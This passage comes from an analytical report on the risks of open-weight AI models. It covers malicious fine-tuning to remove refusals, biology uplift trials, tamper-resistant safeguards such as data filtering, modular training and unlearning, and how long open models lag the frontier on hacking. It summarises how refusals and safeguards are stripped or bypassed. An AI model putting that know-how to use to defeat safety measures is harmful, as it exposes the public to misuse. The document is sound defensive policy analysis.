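| Time | Under a day | Over six months | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 |

The two profiles look about equally capable overall, but they would use a model differently. The researcher already knows the subject and would mainly want help with planning, so a realistic test would give planning tasks to subject experts. The criminal group would want the model to fill gaps in its knowledge of a target.

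The tiers are harder to apply than they look. Zhang says the researcher has little experience with AI beyond consumer services, which fits the lowest tier of technical sophistication, but assigns the second. The taxonomy also treats sophistication as something each attacker needs personally. But with open weights, one skilled person can remove a model's refusals and post the result for thousands of unskilled people to download.

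Even so, it would improve on current practice. Zhang read the safety policies of twelve developers in April 2026. One company, Magic, described the attacker as a talented computer science undergraduate with three months and $1 million of compute. Others wrote only "terrorists", and some did not describe an attacker. Major developers of open-weight models, such as DeepSeek and MiniMax, had mostly published nothing of the kind, although they have the least control over who uses their models.

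*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, suggests that people with some university training in biology may benefit more from a model than complete novices, because they can ask more precise questions and recognize a bad answer. If so, the gain is small for beginners, larger for people with some training and small again for experts, and a trial that recruits only beginners will miss the largest gain.

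### What an attacker could add by fine-tuning

Testing a model only as released can understate its danger, because an attacker may train it further. Before OpenAI released its two gpt-oss models in August 2025, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues tried to make the larger one as dangerous as they could (*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, 2025). They assumed an attacker with machine-learning expertise, specialist data and a compute budget of at least $1 million, but without the means to train such a model from scratch.

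They first rewarded the model for complying with harmful requests. Refusals fell to nearly zero, and general ability hardly suffered. They then trained it to do better at biology tasks with a web browser and, separately, at hacking exercises. They compared the results with those of OpenAI's closed model o3 and the open-weight models DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

In biology, the altered model beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's internal tests and scored lower on the others. On outside tests run with SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, it scored about the same as o3 and 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek R1. It scored below o3 on every cybersecurity test. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below its "High" danger level, which in biology means giving novices meaningful help to create a known threat. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might add a little biological capability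 to what open-weight models already offered, without substantially advancing the frontier.

The researchers acknowledge that they did not fine-tune the rival models in the same way. They therefore underestimated the rivals' worst case and probably overstated how much gpt-oss added. But they used small data sets and simple tools, so a determined attacker might have got more out of gpt-oss than they did. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says that open-weight models in general need testing under malicious fine-tuning and that it is still unclear how to estimate the worst case rigorously.

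The 2025 scores are a poor guide to the danger of Kimi K3.1 Pro or Ergo, which are far stronger and have different competitors. But the finding that most of the improvement in biology came from two relatively easy changes, removing refusals and adding a browser, may still apply to newer models. If it does, a developer can see much of the worst case by testing a model with its refusals removed and ordinary tools attached. However, the finding is based on one model, tested by a developer that wanted to release it.

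### What novices gain in a laboratory

Whereas Wallace and colleagues measured a model's knowledge, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, measured what people can do with AI models. They recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and randomly assigned 77 to use leading AI models and the internet, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, in up to 39 four-hour sessions, participants worked without guidance on five tasks that together stood in for making a virus from its genetic sequence. The staff who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

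Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed the core sequence of tasks. The data are consistent with anything from AI cutting the success rate by three-quarters to AI multiplying it by about 2.6. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of around 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they observed, a trial of this size would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

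The partial results suggest a modest benefit. Participants with AI got further at 21 of 22 intermediate steps, and 69% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% of those without it. When Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks in a statistical model after the fact, they estimated that AI multiplied success at a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because manual technique is easier to copy from a video than from text.

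The trial used closed models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the companies' safety classifiers switched off. This brings them closer to what someone who downloads an open model would have, though nobody had fine-tuned them for the work. The trial also did not cover obtaining materials or setting up a laboratory, which a real group would have to do.

The result is reassuring about complete beginners using the AI of mid-2025. It is much weaker evidence about late 2026, when the best open-weight models are well ahead of anything the participants used. Better models also remove some of the obstacles the participants faced, such as factual errors in one task, where the models often recommended the wrong sequences and materials. Poor manual skill is a more durable obstacle. Hong and colleagues caution against using their results as a worst-case estimate.

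### What newer biological studies add

AI helps much more when the work stays on a computer. Zhang and the biosecurity review both describe a 2026 study in which novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate on biosecurity questions, over eight sets of tasks, as novices with only the internet. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), which tabulates the research on such gains, lists 57 novices in that study. The novices used models of the same generation as those in the laboratory trial, so the difference in results is probably due more to the kind of work than to the quality of the AI.

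Automation could narrow that difference. Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues (2026) found in *ABC-Bench* that every AI agent they tested beat the median expert on three computer-based biology tasks. In three laboratory checks, a robot following instructions written by an OpenAI model assembled DNA correctly. An attacker would still need the robot, the materials and someone to notice errors, but fewer steps would require hands-on skill.

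The newest study with human participants is in Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), published in November with the American company's first open-weight model. Twenty people without a scientific education had five hours to write a plan for a hypothetical laboratory project involving a dangerous virus. Ten used Beam and ten used Moonshot's Kimi K3. An expert graded the plans, and nobody did any laboratory work.

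The Kimi group averaged 6.6 points and the Beam group 0.4, but most of the gap came from one Kimi user who scored 56. Without that score, the Kimi average falls to about 1.1. Eight of the ten Kimi users and nine of the ten Beam users scored zero. Reflection AI concluded that neither model gives novices material help.

That conclusion goes further than the design allows. Every participant used AI, so the study can compare Beam with Kimi K3 but cannot measure what either adds to a web search. The near-universal zeros do suggest that most beginners make no progress in five hours. But the score of 56 should not be dismissed as an outlier, because rare successes matter more than typical results when the risk is catastrophic. Beam also refuses dangerous biology requests far more often than most open-weight models do. Those refusals may explain part of its low score, and someone who downloads the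 model could train them away.

Reflection AI's automated tests point to a higher level of knowledge. The company gave 13 open-weight models a set of questions about practical laboratory work with dangerous human pathogens. The models scored between 48% and 61%, all above a 31% mark that is itself higher than the median expert's score. Beam came first, although only one point separated the top five. So an attacker in late 2026 can download a model from any of several developers and get expert-level answers to such questions. No published trial has measured how much those answers would help a person with some training, several months and a laboratory.

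### When small steps add up

Reflection AI rated Beam's risk "Limited" in biology and in three other areas. The company defines a Limited model as one that does not materially expand the threat compared with similar open-weight models. Even the company's highest cyber rating requires a decisive contribution to harm that an already released open model could not have made. Beam fits the Limited definition fairly well, but so would almost any model about as dangerous as those already available, however dangerous those are.

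The main objection to marginal comparisons is that small increases in risk can add up to a large one. Suppose each release adds 10% to the risk left by the one before. Every developer can truthfully report a small increase, but after eight releases the risk is 1.1⁸, or about 2.14 times, what it was at the start. The increases also grow, from 10% of the original risk at the first release to 19% at the eighth. If each release added 5% instead, the risk would still double by the fifteenth. Wallace and colleagues saw this problem in their own method and urged developers to consider absolute risk too, so that a series of releases does not reach a high or critical level without any clear jump.

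The multiplication assumes that every release advances the frontier of open-weight models, but many do not. If an equally capable model is already available, publishing one more, or even eight more, may add nothing to what attackers can do. The multiplication should count only releases that give attackers something they could not get before.

One remedy is a fixed limit that bars developers from publishing any model that can do a specified dangerous thing, whatever else is available. But once one developer has broken the limit, blocking a second model with the same abilities would not reduce what attackers can do. It would deprive hospitals and small firms of an alternative, and could leave the developer that broke the limit without competitors.

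This reply is strong when the two models are equally useful to an attacker, but equal test scores do not establish that they are. Wallace and colleagues note that models can also differ in how easy they are to fine-tune and run, and in how often they make things up. Reflection AI advertises Beam as needing three to four times less compute to run than many models of its class. This would benefit ordinary users, but it could also give an attacker with little money an existing capability that was previously too expensive.

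Equivalence can also change after release. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) argues that a comparison on release day does not settle how much harm a model will enable, partly because other people keep fine-tuning it. It recommends setting conditions in advance that would trigger a new comparison. A later test can correct the baseline for the next developer, although it cannot recall the weights.

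The two approaches can work together if the marginal comparison uses a fixed starting point. Developers would compare each new model with what was available on an agreed date as well as with its latest rivals. In the example, the eighth developer would have to report an increase of 114% alongside the 10%. An absolute limit would apply to the first release that crossed it, and a marginal test to any later equivalent model. This gives every developer a reason to wait for another to release first, but it also gives the most reckless one a reason to go first. The limit would therefore have to bind every developer able to make the first release.

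## Safeguards that can survive release

A developer could respect such a limit and still publish its model if the published weights lacked the dangerous ability. Most protections in use today cannot do this, because they are part of the developer's service, not the model. For example, Anthropic spots conversations about nuclear weapons with a classifier, a small model that sorts text into categories. Another tool reviews flagged conversations together, and has cleared some that were harmless discussions of the news. Both tools, and decisions about whom to ban, depend on records that a developer does not get from downloaded copies.

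A developer can publish a filter for others to run. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* describes Shieldstral, a small open-weight classifier from Mistral that screens text and images against written rules. Such a filter is useful to a company that hosts a model for the public and wants to protect its users, but an attacker can run the model without it.

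Trained refusals come with the weights, if the developer trained any. Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking tasks set by SaferAI, a safety non-profit, and none of its biology tasks with both peaceful and harmful uses. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the hacking test. But refusal training leaves the model's knowledge in the weights, and anyone who has the weights can train the model further, so refusals mainly stop casual misuse of the original download. In the gpt-oss study, further training removed nearly all refusals with little loss of ability. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards.

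A safeguard is tamper-resistant if it is hard to undo by changing the model's weights. Researchers usually measure this difficulty in training steps, each of which adjusts the weights once using a small batch of examples, or in tokens, the words and word fragments that a model reads. Casper and colleagues report that when outside teams tested defenses that developers had added after training, the best withstood only several hundred steps.

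### Filtering the training data

If a model never learns something dangerous, an attacker has to teach it from the beginning. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested how much harder this makes an attack. They trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 550 billion tokens. One model was trained on all the data, and the others on versions without texts on potentially dangerous biology.

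The filter had two stages. The first passed any document with fewer than two terms from a keyword list, which was more than 90% of documents. In the second, a classifier trained on about 198,000 labelled documents checked the rest. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing used to train the model. For the strictest version, the researchers skipped the classifier and removed every document with two or more listed terms, which was 8.4% of the documents in the main training set.

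The researchers tested the models on questions about biology that is related to weapons but not itself dangerous. They first had to repair the test, because always choosing the longest of the four answers scored 46%. When the models had to judge each answer without seeing the others, the filtered models did no better than chance. They saw no loss on general tests of reasoning and knowledge.

They then retrained the models on 305 million tokens of the kind of text they had filtered out. The filtered models were still substantially resistant after 10,000 steps, while the best defenses added after training had withstood less than a tenth as many. Retraining on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid one of those defenses, but it did not restore the filtered models' missing knowledge.

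The retraining took about 17 hours on two high-end chips, so the need for compute would not stop a determined group from going much further. O'Brien and colleagues expect suitable training material to be the bigger obstacle. The harmless research data and tests they used had cost more than $200,000 to make, and dangerous material would probably be harder to get. That difficulty might stop a small group without experts, but not a state. To prevent misuse, it would have to stop everyone who tries, because any one of them could share the retrained model.

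Filters have worked less well elsewhere. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, removed material on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the training data of Anthropic models. The models' lead over random guessing on a test of harmful knowledge fell by a third, while they kept their useful abilities. Casper and colleagues add that a filter had no useful effect on gpt-oss. Developers rarely publish how much data they removed or how they chose it, so the different results are hard to explain.

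One possible reason is that dangerous facts also appear in harmless documents. An article on growing vegetables in water may contain one sentence about salmonella, and a filter that works on whole documents must either keep the sentence or remove the article. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, hid only the relevant words. Their models, with 61 million to 1.8 billion weights, were too small to have measurable dangerous skills, so Rathi and Radford instead removed medical knowledge and tried to keep biology. One filtered model wrote that "Bone cysts are a type of bacteria", and the largest predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the compute. With whole documents removed, the equivalent fraction was about 1/30.

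Both kinds of filtering worked better in larger models. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) found the same trend in models trained on protein sequences. Leaving viral proteins out of the training data made the models worse at viral proteins but not at others, and the effect grew as model size increased from 35 million to 3 billion weights. Developers typically publish the weights of these specialised biology models, so filtering their training data may be one of the most practical uses of the method.

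However, in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) retested the Deep Ignorance models and dispute that filtering itself made them resistant. They could erase or reverse the difference in relearning speed between the filtered and unfiltered models without changing what either could do at release. Their runs lasted 293 steps, so they do not show what happens over 10,000. After retraining, the filtered model also scored slightly lower than the unfiltered one on questions outside the retraining set, at 54% against 60%, but three runs each are too few to support a firm conclusion. Their result is a good reason not to treat slow relearning in one test as a guarantee of tamper resistance.

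### Modular training

Filtering produces one model with one fixed set of abilities. If a vaccine laboratory needs the virology that everyone else's version lacks, the developer has to train a second model. The company AE Studio and Anthropic developed a cheaper method, which Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, call gradient-routed auxiliary modules, or GRAM. It works as follows:

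1. Before training, the developer adds a small module of extra neurons to every layer of the model for each sensitive subject.
2. When the model reads general text, its shared weights learn in the usual way.
3. When it reads virology, it uses both the shared weights and the virology module to predict the next word. The module always learns from the text, but the shared weights learn from it only part of the time, or never.
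4. After training, the developer can delete the virology module, and most of what the model learned from those texts goes with it.

If *h* is what enters a layer, the layer's output is

*E*₁(*h*) + *m*₂*E*₂(*h*) + … + *m*ₙ*E*ₙ(*h*)

where *E*₁ is the shared part, the other *E*s are the modules, and each *m* is 1 if the developer keeps that module and 0 if not. Four modules give 2⁴, or 16, versions of the model from one training run.

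Roland and colleagues trained a model with 800 million weights on web text, code and scientific papers, with modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language. With modules deleted, the model did about as badly on the missing subjects as models trained on filtered data, and nearly as well on everything else as a model trained on all the data. It also resisted retraining about as well as the filtered models. But Roland and colleagues used only about half a million tokens for the retraining, which they describe as the budget of a limited attacker. O'Brien and colleagues used about 600 times as many.

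Modular training's main advantage over filtering appears when the labels are poor. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), who tested an earlier version of the idea in *Beyond Data Filtering*, point out that when the Deep Ignorance classifier catches 98% of hazardous documents, only 44% of what it flags is hazardous. Keeping more of the useful text would therefore let more dangerous text through. In modular training, unlabelled virology text still tends to collect in the virology module. When Roland and colleagues left half of the data unlabelled, deleting modules reduced the model's performance on the missing subjects to the level an ordinary model reaches 60% of the way through training, compared with 85% for filtering. The model therefore still knew a good deal about those subjects after the modules were deleted.

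The method also worked in models with up to 5 billion weights, and the gap between a model with a module and the same model without it widened with size. But Roland and colleagues caution that larger models were still better than smaller ones at the subjects they were supposed to lack. A very large model without its virology module might therefore be better at virology than a small model with one.

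For an open release, a developer could delete the sensitive modules from the published weights and offer the complete model only to vetted users of its own service. In its July statement on open weights, Anthropic cited the research as a possible way to make such models safer. But according to Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models*, none of its production models uses the method, and they may never use it. If a developer adopted it, many people would get the model's ordinary abilities, but the developer alone would control the dangerous ones, some of which could also bring the most power.

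### Changing a model after training

If a model has already learned something dangerous, its developer can try unlearning, which is further training to suppress particular knowledge. Filtering and modular training don't help at that point. A common unlearning method, RMU, pushes the model's internal activity on dangerous text towards a random pattern while keeping its activity on other text the same. Circuit breaking, a related method, worked about as well as filtering in the Deep Ignorance tests until the researchers began to retrain the models. The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) concludes that unlearning mostly hides knowledge instead of removing it. Even a little further training on unrelated material can bring most of that knowledge back.

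Tamper-resistant training tries to prevent this by simulating the attack in advance. One form, described in the survey, looks for weights *θ* that minimise

max *D*(*θ* + *δ*) + *λL*(*θ*), where |*δ*| ≤ *ρ*

Here *δ* is a change that an attacker might make to the weights, *D* is the dangerous ability left after that change, *L* is the model's error on ordinary text, and *λ* sets how much ordinary ability matters. Training finds the most harmful change of size *ρ* or less, then adjusts the weights so that even this change restores little dangerous ability. This training gives no assurance against changes larger than *ρ*, and an attacker who has the weights can keep modifying them past that limit.

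*Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) also discusses self-destructing models, which developers train so that harmful retraining damages the model's general abilities too. It finds that such defenses improve a model's basic safety but don't remove the harmful knowledge the model has already learned. *TamperBench* (2026), a set of standard tests run on 21 open-weight models, found that current defenses of this general type mostly failed. According to Casper and colleagues, defenses that resist tampering for longer tend to make the model less knowledgeable and less fluent.

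Casper and colleagues suggested that suppression might last longer if developers applied it during the original training. Glarou and Jaggi (2026) tried this with medical knowledge in *DETER*. They filtered medical texts out of the training data, then after every 50 ordinary training steps added one step that made the model worse at predicting some of the removed texts. The table compares their result with the others.

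| Method and test | Largest model (weights) | Retraining | Comparison in the same test | Cost to ordinary ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering documents (O'Brien and colleagues) | 6.9 billion | Resisted up to 305 million tokens | Defenses added after training withstood less than a tenth as much | None seen on general tests |
| Filtering words (Rathi and Radford) | 1.8 billion | 13 times as much as unlearning to undo | Filtering documents took 1.5 times as much as unlearning | Slight loss in biology |
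| Early modular method (Shilov and colleagues) | 254 million | 92 million tokens to undo | Unlearning took 13 million; filtering took 85 to 92 million | 6% slower training on general knowledge |
| GRAM (Roland and colleagues) | 5 billion | Resisted about 0.5 million tokens | Similar to filtering; the same amount mostly reversed unlearning | Small |
| Suppression during training (Glarou and Jaggi) | 1 billion | 2.09 million tokens to undo | Filtering alone took 0.10 million; unlearning took 0.15 million | Little in general, more in biology |

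Comparisons within a row are more informative than comparisons between rows. Glarou and Jaggi undid filtering with 0.10 million tokens, while O'Brien and colleagues could not fully undo it with 305 million. This is probably partly because Glarou and Jaggi stopped as soon as the model predicted medical articles as well as an unfiltered one, whereas O'Brien and colleagues tested it on facts. A model can get much better at predicting articles just by learning their style and vocabulary. Suppression made retraining about 20 times as long, but 2.09 million tokens is still only about 0.01% of the model's original training data.

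### What missing knowledge does not prevent

A model can use dangerous information it never learned if somebody puts it in the prompt or lets the model search for it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 biology questions and gave the models a scientific abstract containing the answer to each. The filtered models did well, but adding circuit breaking made them fail. No combination of defenses withstood both retraining and supplied information.

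This matters less when the information is easy to find, since a person who can search for it gets little extra from the model, and more when the person needs help understanding what they find. Human experts search their own field better than novices do. The same may be true of models, and if so, filtering would still make a model less useful to an attacker. Casper and colleagues knew of no direct test of this in large models. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* calls filtering one of the most durable defenses but for this reason recommends combining it with others.

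Hacking is a harder problem than biology, because attackers and defenders need the same skill in finding flaws. Virology is a fairly separate body of facts, but much of the skill needed for hacking comes from ordinary code, which no developer of a general model would leave out. The GRAM experiments do not settle whether modules can separate hacking skill from ordinary coding skill. The cybersecurity module learned from research papers, while most of the code went to the shared weights. Roland and colleagues also measured how well the model predicted text, not its ability to carry out attacks. Removing the module could therefore weaken a model's understanding of hacking research but leave most of its hacking ability intact.

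Filtering training data also does little to prevent tendencies such as a willingness to insult people or to help with harmful requests, because these require no special knowledge. Some studies found that models trained without toxic text were easier to manipulate in certain ways.

### What remains unsolved

Casper and colleagues list 16 open technical problems, about half of which concern whether a safeguard can survive changes to the weights. One is that nobody can reliably predict which abilities a model will gain from which data. If a developer filters virology out of the training data, a strong model might still infer some of it from the chemistry and general biology that remain. Filters also have to work across many languages, as well as images and video, and a developer may not discover that a filter has failed until after an expensive training run.

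Another problem is that most studies test defenses only against fine-tuning, and a defense that withstands one form of fine-tuning can fail against another. Casper and colleagues also doubt whether resisting thousands of fine-tuning steps is enough, since such an attack may take minutes and cost tens of dollars. They leave open whether any method can create a barrier that matters in practice.

A developer could instead publish only part of the model and keep the remaining layers on its own server. The developer could then still cut users off, so this is not really an open release, but it could be a step towards one. Casper and colleagues note that attackers can easily reconstruct small missing parts, and that researchers do not know how much harder it is to reconstruct larger ones.

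None of these tests used a model near the frontier. The Deep Ignorance models had 6.9 billion weights, while the leading open-weight models now have hundreds of billions or more. The trend towards stronger effects in larger models is encouraging, but it comes from models that had very little of the capability that makes a frontier model dangerous. Even a safeguard that worked on a frontier model would not stop an attacker who could download an equally capable model without it.

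## How long defenders have before open models catch up

New dangerous abilities usually appear in a closed model first. The capability lag is the time between a closed model reaching a level of capability and an open-weight model matching it. During this lag, the closed model's safeguards hold back most attackers, and its developer can let banks, hospitals and software companies use it to find and repair their own weaknesses. Current safeguards rarely remain effective once a model's weights are released, so defenders depend heavily on how long the lag lasts and what they get done before it ends.

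### Measuring the lag

The simplest calculation appears in the work of yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*. Suppose an open-weight model comes out on date *D* with a score of *S*, and *T* is the earliest date on which any closed model scored at least *S*. Then

lag = *D* − *T*

In June 2026, Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.2 scored 51 on Artificial Analysis's index of general ability, a level OpenAI's closed GPT-5.4 had reached 3.4 months earlier. But by June the best closed model, Claude Fable 5, was already at 60. The 3.4-month lag measures how long ago closed models were where open-weight models are now, not how long open-weight models will take to reach 60.

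*How far behind are open models* uses another method, which measures the lag separately at each level of performance. The lag is the time between a closed model first crossing a threshold and an open-weight model crossing the same one, with thresholds usually set every 5%. Suppose closed models reach 50% on a test in January and 60% in April, while open-weight models reach 50% in May and 60% in December. The lag is four months at the lower threshold and eight at the higher one. Anyone who measured in May would have found only the four-month lag, because open-weight models had not yet reached 60%.

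The measured lag depends at least as much on the choice of test as on the method. Across 17 benchmarks, *How far behind are open models?* found a lag of roughly 4 to 6 months on public tests and 8 to 10 months on private ones. Developers can tune their models for public tests or accidentally train on the questions, so the private figure is probably the better guide to real work. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) warn in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* against using one set of tests for all years, because people design each benchmark for the models of its time. Once all new models score close to the maximum on a test, it can no longer show a gap between them.

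Lambert (2026), in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, objects to treating the lag as a single number because that hides which abilities open-weight models have caught up on. A hospital's security team, for example, needs to know how far open models lag in hacking, and a figure that averages hacking with mathematics and essay writing could mislead it badly.

### The July 2026 study of hacking

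In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, measured how far leading open-weight models lag behind the frontier on cyber tasks. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes two kinds of test.

AISI tested the models on 70 short tasks, each of which tested a specific skill, such as finding a flaw in a program, attacking a website or breaking a cipher. Eighteen tasks suited technical people with little security experience, 25 suited people with one to three years, 19 suited people with three to ten years, and 8 needed an expert with more than ten. The models had five attempts at each task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. AISI has 96 such tasks but used these 70 so that it could compare the results with those of older models.

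AISI also had the models attack a simulated company network called The Last Ones. A model starts with a foothold in the network and must complete 32 steps across about 20 machines in four sections. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. Each model made ten attempts of up to 100 million tokens.

| Test | Open-weight model | Closed model at a similar level | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
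| 70 short tasks | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| 70 short tasks | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| 32-step network | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| 32-step network | DeepSeek V4-Pro | None; it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5 | At least 7 months |

AISI's overall finding of a 4 to 7 month lag is for GLM-5.2, which was better at hacking than any other open-weight model it had tested. In internal tests of open-weight models released between January and September 2025, AISI had found a lag of 6 to 10 months. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 at all four levels of difficulty on the short tasks. In the simulated network, it kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI could not tell whether the model lacked the skill for the next step or had trouble keeping a long plan going. If the trouble was planning, an attacker might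 get further by improving the software that directs the model.

The open-weight models were also cheaper. On tasks that both models in a pair solved every time, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. In the other pair, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28, about a forty-fifth as much. A full attempt at the network cost roughly $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. These figures use the developers' advertised prices, but AISI ran the open-weight models through other hosts, so actual costs may differ. A lag in months doesn't capture this price difference, which lets an attacker with months-old capabilities try many more targets for the same money.

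AISI lists several limits to its study. It did not tune the open-weight models for the tests, so it probably underestimated them slightly. It treats the network result as weaker evidence than the short-task results because it had fewer networks to test on. The networks had no human defenders, no defensive software and no penalty for setting off alarms, all of which an attacker might face in a real company. The study covers only hacking. AISI also warns that its figures do not predict whether open-weight models will repeat the large jumps that two closed models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, made in April.

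CAISI, the American government's testing center, judged that GLM-5.2 probably had the strongest hacking ability of any open-weight model at its release but was still significantly weaker than the strongest closed American models.

### Later measurements

Z.ai announced its next model, GLM-5.3, on 14 August. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), the company had trained it specifically to find security flaws, and it scored 84.5% on a public test of finding known flaws. Claude Fable 5 scored lower, so judging by that test alone, there was no lag left.

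A broader measurement gave a very different result. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026), Barry used an index of hacking ability from the research institute Epoch AI and found that GLM-5.3, the index's best open-weight model, scored as well as closed models had 6 to 7 months earlier. This lag is at the long end of AISI's July range. Barry and AISI used different tests, so the comparison does not show that the lag grew over the summer, but it does count against the idea that the lag is steadily shrinking.

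Anthropic's researchers were more alarmed. Mythos Preview was the first model that could build sophisticated attacks on software from start to finish without human help. Five months later, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) wrote in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that GLM-5.3 also had strong abilities of this kind. Simple techniques got past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of their simulated tests, but failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic sells a competing product and gains if customers think GLM-5.3 is dangerous. If we count Barry's 6 to 7 months back from the August release, we reach January or February, before Mythos Preview existed. Anthropic's finding is still compatible with Barry's, because GLM-5.3 could have acquired Mythos Preview's most worrying skill while remaining weaker at hacking overall.

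The lag also depends on how reliably a model has to succeed. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete The Last Ones, in April. Moonshot's Kimi K3 also completed it, in one of ten attempts, in a test that UK AISI / CAISI (2026) published in July. The lag is about three months if any success counts, and one success may be enough for a criminal who can try ten times.

The lag has been shorter for general ability than for hacking. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives an average of about three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026. AISI's earlier *Frontier AI Trends Report* gave a range of 4 to 8 months, based on other people's data.

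| Date of the measurement | Ability | Lag | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models from January to September 2025 | Hacking | 6 to 10 months | AISI |
| October 2025 | General | About 3 months | Epoch AI |
| May 2026 | General | 4 months | Epoch AI |
| July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months | AISI |
| October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months | Barry |
| December 2026 | General | About 3 months | Raschka |

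Defenders who plan for open-weight models to catch up in hacking after about four months would be cautious by most of these figures, though not all. In all of them, the lag is measured from a model that outsiders could test. If a developer keeps a stronger model to itself for half a year, open-weight models take longer to match it, but defenders gain nothing from the extra time unless somebody warns them or lets them use the model.

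### What open models have to match next

After Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones, AISI built harder networks with advice from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). The hardest, called Zero Energy, has stronger security controls, and its designers did not plant a way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) reports that both OpenAI models broke into it in every completed run. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. The median cost was $168.

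AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, so the result is a fair guide to what an equally capable open-weight model could do. But the test was easier than a real attack on a well-run company, because nobody was defending the network and a setup error gave the models some extra access at the start.

GPT-6.2 Astra came out in mid-November 2026. An open-weight model would match it between mid-March and mid-June 2027 if the lag is 4 to 7 months, or in September if it is the longest lag AISI measured in 2025. These dates assume that open-weight developers can follow a sudden jump as quickly as they followed gradual progress. Nobody knows whether they can, though GLM-5.3 suggests they can follow part of a jump within five months. NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) treats the result as a change in the risk to every organization. That seems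 right, because an organization that starts a large security program now may have only until spring 2027 to finish it.

### Who gets the time

A short lag benefits the companies and governments that rely on open weights, because a few developers have exclusive use of the newest abilities for less time. But a longer lag is better for a programmer who has hundreds of flaws to repair before open models catch up.

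But a long lag does not help all defenders equally. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected defenders, in a program called Project Glasswing, and they found more than 10,000 flaws in important software, according to Fasano and colleagues. A developer outside the project could benefit only if a participant reported a flaw in the developer's work. In June, the US order shut foreign defenders out of Mythos 5. So a longer lag gives more time to the defenders that a company and its government choose, and it gives that company and government more power.

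An invented example shows how the lag combines with the speed of repair. A closed model gains a new ability, and defenders start work that day. They need *R* months to repair the weaknesses it can exploit, and an open-weight model matches the ability after *L* months. Attackers who depend on open weights then have this long to use it:

exposure = *R* − *L*, or zero if *R* is smaller than *L*

| Repair time | Exposure with a 4-month lag | Exposure with a 7-month lag |
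|---|---|---|
| 1 month | None | None |
| 6 months | 2 months | None |
| 24 months | 20 months | 17 months |

The 6-month repair might be a large company replacing old software, and the 24-month one might be the development of a medical countermeasure, such as a vaccine against a new virus. Three extra months of lag would remove all of the company's exposure, but only 15% of the exposure during the vaccine's development. If the company learned of the problem two months late, it would be exposed for four months at the shorter lag and one month at the longer. Z.ai delayed publishing GLM-5.3's weights by two weeks while it tested and strengthened the model's safeguards and gave selected security partners access. A delay of that length would cut the company's original two months of exposure to about a month and a half.

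The formula leaves out attackers who do not need an open-weight model. A state with its own frontier model can attack from the first day. The formula also treats everyone as finishing repairs on the same date, but some organizations repair a flaw overnight and others never do.

### How quickly defenders repair

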